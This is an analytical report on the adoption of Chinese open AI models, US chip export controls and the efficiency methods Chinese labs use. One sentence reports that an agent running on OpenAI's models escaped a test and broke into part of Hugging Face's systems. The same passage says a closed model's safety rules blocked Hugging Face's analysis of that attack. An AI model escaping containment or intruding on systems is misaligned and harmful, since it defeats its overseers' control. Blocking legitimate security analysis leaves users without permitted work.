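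Both sets of traffic figures date from 2025, before Moonshot released Kimi K3 and before most of the growth in Chinese models' traffic on OpenRouter. They would not show a public shift toward Chinese chatbots in 2026, though a Chinese chatbot would have had to grow enormously to come near ChatGPT.

### Use in other countries

Chinese services' share of chatbot visits varies widely between countries. In the first eight months of 2025, it was more than 10% in 30 countries and more than 20% in 11. In Yemen it rose from 5.1% in 2024 to 35.3%, and in the United States from 0.4% to 4.4%. The share rose in all 135 countries, with the largest increases in Russia and parts of the Middle East, Africa and South America, and the smallest in Europe, Australia and much of Asia.

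Wang and Siler-Evans found that Chinese services tended to have a larger share in poorer countries after DeepSeek R1 became available. The correlation with income per person was −0.25, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. It remained statistically significant after they controlled for political freedom and each country's use of Chinese services the year before. But income accounts for only about 6% of the variation in Chinese services' share between countries.

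Access probably matters more in some places. Republic World (2026) reported in January that few people used DeepSeek in North America and Europe, but its use had surged in Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, where American services face restrictions or people have limited access to foreign technology. DeepSeek was also popular in many countries where Huawei and other Chinese companies sold phones with it as the default chatbot. Some of its success abroad therefore comes from a lack of competition and might not last if American services became easy to use in those countries.

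Microsoft's widely quoted *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who have used a generative AI product from any company. The estimates do not measure use of Chinese models specifically. To produce them, Microsoft adjusts its own anonymous usage data for differences in devices, internet access and population. In March 2026 the share was 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates, 63.4% in Singapore, 48.6% in Norway and 47.8% in France.

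Microsoft's estimates of AI use in the second half of 2025 were 28.3% for the United States and 16.3% for China. Luong cites them as part of the evidence that American models lead in everyday use, but they measure how many people in each country use AI, regardless of which country's AI they use. A person in France who uses DeepSeek, for example, raises the French figure. Luong also notes that Microsoft's coverage of China is less robust. If the Chinese estimate is right, China would have more than twice as many AI users as the United States, because it has about four times as many people. That gives Chinese companies a very large market at home.

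### The claim about 80% of start-ups

The most quoted figure for business use comes from one investor's remark. In August 2025, *The Economist* quoted Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, as saying there was an "80% chance" that a start-up was using a Chinese open-source model. Casado was talking about the companies his firm deals with, and his figure was a guess from experience, not a survey result.

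Others then applied the number to larger groups of companies. Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory* used the quotation to support its statement that most American start-ups were starting with Chinese models. Luong called the estimate rough but applied it to all US start-ups, and added that they were using Chinese base models to make derivatives, which the quoted remark doesn't say. *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate*, from the Washington think tank American Action Forum, says that 80% of "developers building with open-source tools" use Chinese ones, which looks like another version of the same estimate.

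That last version is probably the closest to what Casado meant. A great many start-ups simply pay for access to Claude or GPT and use no open-source model. If the 80% covers only start-ups that use open models, the share of all start-ups that use Chinese models depends on how many use open ones. The American Action Forum cites an OpenRouter report in which open models had about a third of usage in late 2025. If a third of start-ups used open models, 80% of that third would be about 27% of all start-ups; if a fifth did, it would be 16%. The popular version, that 80% of all start-ups use Chinese models, would require every start-up in the country to use an open model.

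The estimate that between a sixth and a quarter of start-ups use Chinese models rests on one investor's impression from the summer of 2025 and on the assumption that start-ups resemble OpenRouter's customers. Such a share would still be remarkable for products that were hardly known in the United States two years earlier, and it may well have risen since that summer.

### What companies told House investigators

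The best evidence about individual companies comes from the two House committees that investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the committees requested documents and briefings, and reviewed written answers and internal model evaluations.

Airbnb told investigators that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day.

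DoorDash uses more Chinese models but apparently depends less on most of them. Its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and the company had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families in ways it called "non-trivial". That meant at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The threshold is low for a company of DoorDash's size, since 25 families at $5,000 each would come to only $125,000. DoorDash said it might need up to six months, the figure that made the headlines, to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but could move most of its other uses to different models almost immediately.

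Anysphere built Composer 2, a model for its product Cursor, on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Cursor had more than a million daily users when Composer 2 launched, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). An outside developer discovered the connection within hours, and the committees stressed that the public learned of it from the developer, not from Anysphere.

These three cases show that large American companies use Chinese models for real work, but they can't be used to estimate how many others do. When the committees wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere in April, both were already known to use Chinese models. Luong had named Airbnb as a Qwen user in March, and the origin of Composer 2 was public by then. The committees added DoorDash in July, and they call the cases "illustrative, not exhaustive". They were also arguing against China's conduct, and in the headline of their press release, the House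 Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), they accuse China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. In the part of the report that Bot Mutiny reviewed, they do not accuse any of the three companies of breaking the law.

### Other companies

Press reports from the summer of 2026 suggest that use of Chinese models was growing quickly, though they rely mostly on the impressions of executives and investors. AP (2026) reported on 26 July that Chinese models were making inroads in the United States, and opened its article with Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of the browser maker Mozilla. A week earlier, in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Krikorian had compared using the most advanced models for everyday work to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods". Augusto Marietti, chief executive of the software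 company Kong, told Axios that use of open-weight models had surged in the previous three months because the flagship models were too expensive.

Statements like these are often about open models in general, but readers can easily take them as evidence about Chinese ones. For example, the American Action Forum reports that open models, including some from China, handle about 25% of AT&T's AI use, and that AT&T expects this share to reach 80%. Chinese models could account for nearly all of the current 25% or very little of it.

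Alex Brunicki, a partner at the investment firm Backed VC, said in Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) that many companies were adapting open models to particular industries by fine-tuning them on specialised data. Luong's second loop requires this kind of use.

Chinese models attract users for reasons other than price. After an agent running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with a closed model, but the model's safety rules blocked the work. The company then switched to an open model from Z.ai, which did the analysis and let Hugging Face keep sensitive data on its own machines, the American Action Forum reports. A customer who needs to control the model has to use an open one, and many of the strongest open models are Chinese.

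### Why the use of downloaded models is hard to see

Airbnb and DoorDash both said they had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. The 80,000 exchanges a day at Airbnb therefore do not show up in Alibaba's sales. RAND's method also misses them because they are not visits to a Chinese website, and download counts barely reflect them. The IANS report notes that spending figures can be a poor measure of how widely companies use the technology.

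Closed models are far easier to track, because every request goes through the developer or a cloud company under contract with it. OpenAI knows how many people use ChatGPT and what they pay, while Alibaba has no such record for Qwen models that run on other companies' servers. Any comparison based on revenue, subscriptions or web traffic will therefore favour American companies, by an amount nobody can currently calculate.

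Asking companies would help, but only with models they know about. A firm whose programmers use Composer 2 might truthfully answer that it has never installed a Chinese model. The House committees learned about DoorDash's 25 model families because Congress can demand answers that an ordinary researcher can't. Luong lists the lack of standard measures of deployment among the gaps Congress could consider, and thinks it is premature to compare how the two countries' models are used in applications.

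### Models used in scientific research

Scientists usually have to say in their papers which models they used, so outsiders can count the use of models in research. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched the full text of 21 million articles for the names of language models. Many of these names have other meanings (Gemini is also a constellation), so Dunivin trained a program to check that a passage was about the model. A second program judged whether the researchers had used the model or only mentioned it, and a third removed statements about using AI to help write the paper. Dunivin used a Chinese open model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to label the training examples. The second program agreed with those labels 89% of the time.

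This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. Dunivin separated those that used one family of models from those that used several. A paper with several families often compares them, so its authors may include a model without preferring it. A paper with only one family is better evidence of what researchers choose when they need a tool. In the first half of 2026 the shares were:

| Model family | Country of developer | Papers using one family (16,125) | Papers using several (29,000) |
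|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | United States | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen | China | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | United States | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| Gemini | United States | 6.2% | 32.9% |
| Claude | United States | 4.0% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek | China | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Mistral | France | 0.8% | 12.1% |

GPT's share of the single-family papers has almost halved since 2023, when it was 80.9%. Open models of all origins accounted for 44.0% of single-family papers in 2026, and 60.5% of those papers used Chinese models, so Chinese open models accounted for about 27% of the total. Most of that share is Qwen, as on Hugging Face. Researchers who chose one family picked Qwen seven times as often as DeepSeek, although DeepSeek is far better known to the public.

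Published papers can lag the experiments they describe by months, and Dunivin expects newer models such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS and the latest versions of Kimi to appear more often in the coming year. Scientists' choices are also a poor guide to what companies in general use. Many scientists want to keep a fixed copy of a model so that others can repeat the experiment, and a closed model can change or disappear.

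Much of the Chinese share comes from researchers in China. Adjusting for a paper's date and field, Dunivin estimates that in 2026 a paper using a single model family had a 37.1% chance of using a Chinese open model if its first or last author worked at a Chinese institution, and a 9.2% chance if it had no visible link to China. Researchers at Chinese institutions were no more likely than those with no link to China to use open models from elsewhere (15.0% of papers, against 18.5%). A general enthusiasm for open science would have raised their use of both groups of models. Possible reasons for the gap include language, price and what colleagues already use, but Dunivin's data cannot separate them.

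These estimates depend on knowing where the authors work, which was known for only about 40% of Qwen papers from 2026. Excluding papers with unknown affiliations lowers the estimates. Open models had 44.0% of all single-family papers in 2026, but only 35.8% of those with known affiliations. Affiliations are missing most often for recent papers by authors with Chinese names, so the true figure for Chinese institutions is probably well above 37.1%, while the figure for everyone else may be more accurate.

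Among researchers with no link to China, use of Chinese open models rose from 0.3% in 2023 to 9.2% in 2026. These researchers still chose a closed model in about 72% of papers, and the open models they chose were twice as likely to come from outside China as from inside it.

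## What the US chip controls restrict

American companies need a government licence to sell advanced AI chips to Chinese companies such as Alibaba. The controls don't stop an American company such as Airbnb from buying any number of Nvidia chips to run Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers. Chinese laboratories have much less computing power than their American rivals, but they still get a good deal of it through licensed sales, rented data centres, smuggling and chips made in China.

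The people who download an open model supply the chips to run it, so a model can spread around the world even if its developer is short of chips. The spread of Chinese open models therefore doesn't show that the controls have failed.

### Which chips need a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, enforces the controls. They cover chips exported from the United States and chips made abroad with American technology, including those that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes for Nvidia.

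BIS judges a chip mainly by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × length of each operation in bits

A chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so multiplying its speed by the numbers' length in bits allows a fair comparison. Nvidia's H200, for example, does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Under thresholds that BIS set in October 2023, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China. So does a chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. The density test stops a company from avoiding the limit by splitting one powerful chip into several small ones.

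Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to stay under the limits. The original rules of October 2022 covered only chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China with slower connections. The 2023 rules dropped the connection-speed test and covered both chips. Nvidia then made the H20, with a total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,370, just under a lower limit of 2,400 for chips of its performance density.

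| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China |
| October 2023 | New thresholds, which cover the A800 and H800 |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more equipment |
| January 2025 | Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system |
| April and May 2025 | Trump administration requires a licence for the H20 and says it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
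| December 2025 and January 2026 | Trump administration allows H200 sales to approved Chinese buyers |
| November 2026 | New controls on chips in data centres that Chinese companies rent abroad |

The controls also apply to the machines that make chips. Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to supply Chinese factories with equipment for advanced processors, roughly those of the 14- to 16-nanometre generation and newer. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, to sell those machines to China. Chinese factories can still make fairly advanced chips with older equipment, but the process takes more steps and produces more faulty chips. In 2024, BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the controls. This memory sits next to the processor in an AI chip and supplies it with data, so a factory that can make the processor may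 still lack an essential part.

### Sales of Nvidia's H200

The H200 is the most powerful Nvidia chip that Chinese companies may buy. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says the US agreed to allow the sales in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began to consider export applications individually, subject to security conditions, according to a Reuters report that Ya Libnan republished as *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The January policy covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and some AMD chips fall within both limits, but Nvidia's two newer generations, Blackwell and Rubin, do not.

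Nvidia had to route H200 chips bound for China through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Huang argued in April that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". Opponents of the sales wanted to deny Chinese laboratories the computing power altogether.

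Nvidia and AMD sought permission to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, about a quarter, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Tencent could buy 150,000, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). These four companies account for less than a third of the approved chips.

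Far fewer chips have been delivered than approved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the records, which run from December 2025 to 11 May 2026, list the chips as "Approved, not shipped". Beijing may have been part of the reason. Reuters reported in January that Chinese customs officials had told agents that H200s were not permitted.

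Nvidia later sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the three months to 25 October 2026. Nvidia did not say how many chips it sold, but at an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 each, the total would be 80,000 to 96,000, or about a tenth of the number approved. Sales between mid-May and late July could add to this.

On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had none in its forecast. She gave no reason. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the halt raised doubts about the future of the licensing agreement. Huang had resigned five days before Kress's statement and returned on 23 November, but at the start of December Lau and colleagues still described shipments as halted.

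Because of the halt, licensed H200s cannot have contributed much to the spread of Chinese models so far. None had arrived by 11 May. By then, Chinese models had been ahead in downloads for nine months and the commission had published *Two Loops*.

### Rented data centres

A Chinese company can also use restricted chips without importing them. It can rent time on machines in another country, send its data over the internet and download the trained model. Until November 2026, the controls dealt mainly with where chips went and who bought them, so a data-centre operator in Malaysia, for example, could buy Nvidia's chips and rent them to a Chinese laboratory.

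On 19 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said China had exploited such loopholes "for years", in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

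The rule requires a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if the seller knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for its clients, gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12,000,000, or about 760 H200s. At 40% of full speed, a common rate in training, 760 H200s would take about 19 months to do the computing that Luong reports for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The threshold therefore allows small projects but not the training of a large model in a reasonable time.

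BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work between them. The rule also applies if the operator takes on Chinese customers after buying the chips. Operators that were already providing this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions".

Sellers now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in the United States. BIS cited the risk that chips sent to those countries would end up elsewhere. The same rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on the weights of certain AI models.

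It is too early to see any effect from the rule. One weakness is that it depends on what the seller knows about the data centre's customers, and a Chinese company can rent through a subsidiary or an intermediary. The rule goes by a subsidiary's ultimate parent company, but the seller still has to find out who that is. Morrison Foerster also calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of past rentals "contestable", so some operators may challenge them.

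Rented computing is hard to measure. It doesn't appear in China's chip imports because no goods cross the Chinese border, and surveys that sort data centres by location count it as Malaysian or Singaporean.

### Stockpiles, smuggling and Chinese chips

Chips that Chinese companies bought legally before a rule changed still work. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast in July 2024 that Nvidia would deliver more than a million H20s to China that year. BIS approved 879,000 chips between December 2025 and May 2026. If all of these were H200s, they would have almost six times the processing performance of a million H20s, because an H20 has less than a sixth of the TPP of an H200.

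Estimates of chip smuggling are very uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The middle estimate would exceed the likely number of H200s that Nvidia delivered legally in the three months to October 2026.

The boundary between legal and illegal trade is not always clear. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, some of Nvidia's licence requests relied on intermediaries that may have been fronts for smuggling. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues also cite a *New York Times* investigation that found BIS had approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy H200s or build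 servers with them. Some of the approved companies had ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military.

Washington has the least power over the supply of chips that China makes itself. Huawei is the leading Chinese maker, with its Ascend series. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Kessler had an interest in showing that the equipment controls worked, and his estimate is now 18 months old. BIS later approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, more than four times Kessler's maximum for Huawei.

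Chinese factories could also make fewer chips than Huawei's output suggested. Officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, that Huawei had used shell companies to get TSMC to make more than two million of the main processors for its Ascend 910B. The newer 910C uses two of these processors, so the stock was enough for about a million 910Cs without any processors made in China.

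BIS later told TSMC and other contract manufacturers to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule gives them fewer ways to show that a chip is not restricted when BIS has not approved its designer. As the old stock runs out, Huawei will depend more on what Chinese factories can make with the equipment they have.

### Investment and total computing power

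American companies spend several times as much on data centres and chips as Chinese ones. Luong cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google would invest at least $350 billion in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, SenseTime and Kingsoft Cloud, a ratio of about nine to one. Bank of America's estimate for China was up to $98 billion, which lowers the ratio to between three and four to one.

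Both ratios are incomplete because the American total excludes companies such as xAI and Oracle, and the smaller Chinese figure excludes ByteDance and the state telecom companies. Investment figures also give little indication of how much computing power each dollar buys.

Luong also cites Bloomberg Intelligence's 2026 forecasts of more than $400 billion for the four American companies and no growth in China. The American figure was probably too low. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026 alone, more than double the figure a year earlier, although some of its customers are outside the United States. The $2.4 billion from licensed sales to China was about 2% of that revenue.

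The best public comparison of computing power is a list of AI supercomputers that researchers at Epoch AI compiled in early 2025. The United States had about 75% of the listed performance and China about 15%. The list covered only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world total, and Chinese companies have become more secretive about their machines, so China's true share could be higher. The list also grouped machines by location, so machines that a Chinese laboratory rented in Malaysia counted as Malaysian.

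The five-to-one ratio falls between the two investment ratios, which makes it more plausible. Nvidia's sales suggest the gap did not close in 2026, unless smuggling, foreign rentals and Huawei added far more than anyone has documented.

### Whether the controls have failed

Chinese open models spread while the controls were in force, but that does not show what would have happened without the controls. With all the chips they wanted, Chinese laboratories might have trained better models and pulled ahead of American laboratories. They might also have kept those models closed and sold access to them. Nobody can observe that outcome, so the case for or against the controls has to rest on indirect evidence.

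Downloads are poor evidence of whether the chip controls work, because an open model needs few of its developer's chips after training. Airbnb's use of Qwen, for example, takes up none of Alibaba's chips. The developer of a closed model, by contrast, needs more chips for every new customer. A Chinese company that can't get enough chips to serve the world therefore has a good reason to publish its weights and let others run the model, so one would expect wide use of open models whether the controls worked or failed.

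There is better evidence that Chinese companies are short of chips. Nvidia and AMD sought permission to sell 3.4 million chips, under a 25% tariff, which they would hardly have done if they thought Chinese customers had enough. Sellers may seek permission for more chips than they expect to deliver, but even a much smaller number would indicate strong demand. Luong's figures for the largest training runs of 2025 also suggest a shortage, with xAI using about 33 times as much computing for Grok 4 as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. If the 75,000 chips that BIS approved for Alibaba were all H200s running at 40% of full speed, they would take more than six months to do as much computing as Grok 4's training run.

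Not all of the gap comes from the controls. American technology companies earn more and can raise more money, so they would probably have built more data centres even without them. Chinese customers are also reluctant to pay for software, which makes a very expensive model a worse investment in China. If Beijing did keep H200s out in early 2026, it caused part of the shortage itself, perhaps to give Huawei a market.

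The controls were also never strict enough to cleanly test whether restricting chips works. Chinese laboratories trained models on chips that Nvidia had designed to fit under the limits, and they rented restricted chips abroad. The US government tightened the rules, then allowed sales of the H200, then tightened the rules again. The success of models such as DeepSeek V3 shows that these controls did not stop a good laboratory from building a strong model, but it is weak evidence about what stricter controls would have done.

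The same evidence can support a different criticism, that the controls changed Chinese laboratories' work in ways that now help them. A laboratory with few chips has more reason to work on methods that save computing, and one that fears losing access to American technology has more reason to support models and software that everyone can copy. Huawei set a precedent when it developed OpenHarmony, an open operating system that other companies could build on, after American restrictions cut it off from parts of Google's Android system.

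Chinese laboratories can shift to openness while still being short of chips. They may have learned to use computing power more efficiently and still be weaker than they would have been with more chips. The controls could then have slowed the development of the best Chinese models while speeding up the spread of the others. That would help Washington at the frontier but hurt it in the part of the competition that Luong emphasises.

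### What happened around the announcements

One study, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026), tried to measure the shift to openness by counting forks of software projects on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. A fork is a copy of a project that a developer makes in their own account, usually to change or build on it. The study compared the weeks around four US policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 and the export rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

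Weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 for language-model projects in the group that Jin and colleagues associate with China, and by 0.012 for those in the group they associate with the United States. Jin and colleagues also compared these changes with changes in projects unrelated to language models, to separate interest in AI from a general rise in activity. The difference between the countries was largest around the export controls that directly limited access to advanced chips.

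The two groups are a rough approximation. GitHub's records do not show where a developer lives, so Jin and colleagues sorted forks by time of day, assigning those made before 18:00 to the Chinese group and later ones to the American group. If the times are in UTC, the usual standard for GitHub data, the Chinese group covers 18 hours of the day, including the whole European working day and the morning in New York. It would then include many developers outside China, and its forks could rise more just because it covers three times as many hours.

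Other events may explain part of the rise. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, within the five weeks after that month's export rule, which gave developers good reason to copy projects related to language models regardless of the rule. The October 2022 controls came on the last day of China's National Day holiday, so Chinese activity was probably unusually low in the baseline week before them. The comparison with other software should correct for much of the holiday effect, but not for the effect of a new language model. The CHIPS Act mainly subsidises American chip factories, so it is a weaker test of how developers react to losing access to chips.

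Jin and colleagues then searched the titles and abstracts of AI preprints for terms related to saving computing, including model compression, more efficient training and running AI on phones. After the 2022 controls, Chinese output in this area grew relative to American output, which fits the idea that a shortage of chips led researchers towards efficiency. But they compared the number of contributions, not the share of each country's AI research, and they report that Chinese AI research as a whole grew sharply relative to American research. Chinese output on efficiency could therefore have grown relative to American output even if Chinese researchers had devoted the same share of their work to it as before.

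The study also traces where Chinese models have spread. Researchers in the two countries mention them at similar rates, while American patents hardly mention them. Dunivin, who counted papers that used a model, not just mentioned one, found a large gap between Chinese institutions and others. Neither result shows whether the chip controls caused the spread.

Jin and colleagues cautiously describe the controls as "associated" with the growth of China's open ecosystem. Their own history of Chinese policy supports this caution. The Chinese government promoted open and collaborative innovation in its 2015 "Internet Plus" strategy, and its 2021 five-year plan called for support for open-source communities, a year before the first broad chip controls. American restrictions may have strengthened a Chinese preference for open models that already existed.

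## How Chinese labs train strong models with fewer chips

Chinese laboratories make up for part of their chip shortage with model designs that do less arithmetic for each token, and with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. They also need far less computing to reach a given level of ability once others have shown how. American officials and companies say Chinese developers were also helped by copying from closed American models through false accounts. By most estimates from mid-2026, the best Chinese models were four to eight months behind the best American ones.

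### Computing used for individual models

The largest training runs that Luong lists for 2025 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations for xAI's Grok 4 and 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, a ratio of 33. Epoch AI has the same two figures in its database and marks both as speculative. It also gives each model a score that combines the results of many tests:

| Model | Developer | Release | Training operations | Confidence | Score |
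|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 125.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (updated) | DeepSeek | March 2025 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 136.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 139.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 145.1 |
| Qwen3-235B (Thinking) | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 145.3 |
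| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 145.3 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150.0 |

Grok 4 is a poor model to compare against because, if the estimates are right, GPT-5 beat it with about an eighth of the computing. By the same estimates, GPT-5 used only 4.4 times as much computing as Qwen3-Max. Qwen3-Max is also an odd choice for a paper about open models, because Alibaba sells access to it and has not published its weights. The open Chinese models in the table used far less computing, about as much as OpenAI's open model, GPT-OSS 120B. Kimi K2 Thinking is a fairer comparison for GPT-5, which took about 16 times as much computing and scored five points higher.

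The table also shows how much a laboratory gains by coming later. DeepSeek-V3 came two years after GPT-4 and scored almost 11 points higher with a sixth of the computing. By then, researchers everywhere had better data and methods, and DeepSeek could skip approaches that had already failed for others. However, the figures cover only the training of the finished model. Laboratories also need chips for experiments and failed runs, and a laboratory that has to find new methods itself probably needs more chips for this work.

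### Mixture of experts

The best-known way to reduce computation is the mixture of experts, a design that uses only a small part of the model's weights for each token. A language model passes every token through a stack of layers, and a dense model uses all the weights in each layer. A mixture of experts splits the largest part of a layer into many small networks, called experts, and adds a router that chooses which ones process each token.

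Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes how the model processes a token. In each layer, a router scores all 384 experts for that token and picks the eight with the highest scores. Those eight process the token, along with one shared expert that processes every token. The layer adds up their outputs, giving more weight to experts with higher scores, and passes the result to the next layer, which has its own router and experts. The experts' specialties develop during training, without anyone assigning them, and seldom match a topic such as chemistry.

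Each expert has about 44 million weights, and 60 of the model's 61 layers have experts:

Total weights in experts: 60 layers × 385 experts × 44 million ≈ 1.02 trillion

Weights in experts used per token: 60 layers × 9 experts × 44 million ≈ 24 billion

Including the parts that every token passes through, Kimi K2 uses 32.6 billion of its 1.04 trillion weights for each token. Each active weight takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the model does about 65 billion operations per token. A dense model of the same size would do about 2.1 trillion, so Kimi K2 needs about 3% as much computing per token.

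Training takes about three times as many operations per token as running the model, because the computer must also work out how to change each weight. Moonshot trained the base model on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took 6 × 32.6 billion × 15.5 trillion, or about 3 × 10²⁴, operations. A dense model of the same size would have needed almost 10²⁶, more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5.

The 3% figure exaggerates the benefit, though, because a dense model with a trillion weights would also be better than Kimi K2. It is more useful to compare models of equal quality. Moonshot trained a series of small models with the same number of active weights but different numbers of experts, and measured how well they predicted text. To match the quality of a model that used one expert in 48, as Kimi K2 does, a model that used one in eight needed 1.69 times as much computing, while one that used one in 32,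 as DeepSeek-V3 does, needed only 1.15 times as much.

The chips must still hold every expert in memory, because the router may send the next token to any of them. During Kimi K2's training, the weights and the running totals of changes to them took up about 6 terabytes, which Moonshot spread over groups of 256 chips. The experts sit on different chips, so tokens must travel between chips in every layer, which makes the connections a bottleneck. Moonshot used H800s, which have slower connections because of the first American export rules. Its engineers arranged the work so that a chip could process one batch of tokens while another was in transit. They also designed the training to run on any multiple of 32 machines, since the number available tends to change during a long run.

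Later Chinese models are larger still. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, which by the same arithmetic took about 10²⁵ operations, three times as many as Kimi K2 but a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token. It has 104 billion active weights, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), which examined the published files. If Moonshot trained K3 on as much text as DeepSeek used, the run took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, somewhat more than Qwen3-Max. K3 is free to download, but Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends running it on 64 or more linked chips, which few organisations can do themselves.

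### Savings in attention, precision and training

Attention, the step in which a model compares each new token with the earlier ones, also takes a lot of computation and memory, and mixture of experts does little to reduce either. The model keeps a set of numbers in memory for every earlier token, so the computation and memory needed grow as the text gets longer.

DeepSeek-V4 compresses this record in two ways. In some layers it merges the numbers for every four tokens into one entry, and a small network picks out the entries most relevant to the new token, as Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* explains. In other layers it compresses the record much more heavily and compares the new token with all of it. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10% as much memory for this record, even though it has more active weights. Moonshot's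 Kimi K3 instead keeps a summary of fixed size in 69 of its 93 layers, however long the text is.

Moonshot reduced the computing Kimi K2 needs in an older and simpler way, by giving it half as many attention heads as DeepSeek-V3. Attention heads are the units that compare parts of a text in parallel. In earlier tests, doubling their number improved predictions by only about 0.5 to 1.2% but raised the computing needed for a 128,000-token text by 83%.

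These methods save little in the main stage of training, when the model reads short stretches of text (4,096 tokens for most of Kimi K2's training). They save more later, when the model writes long solutions to problems, and after release, when customers give it whole programs to repair.

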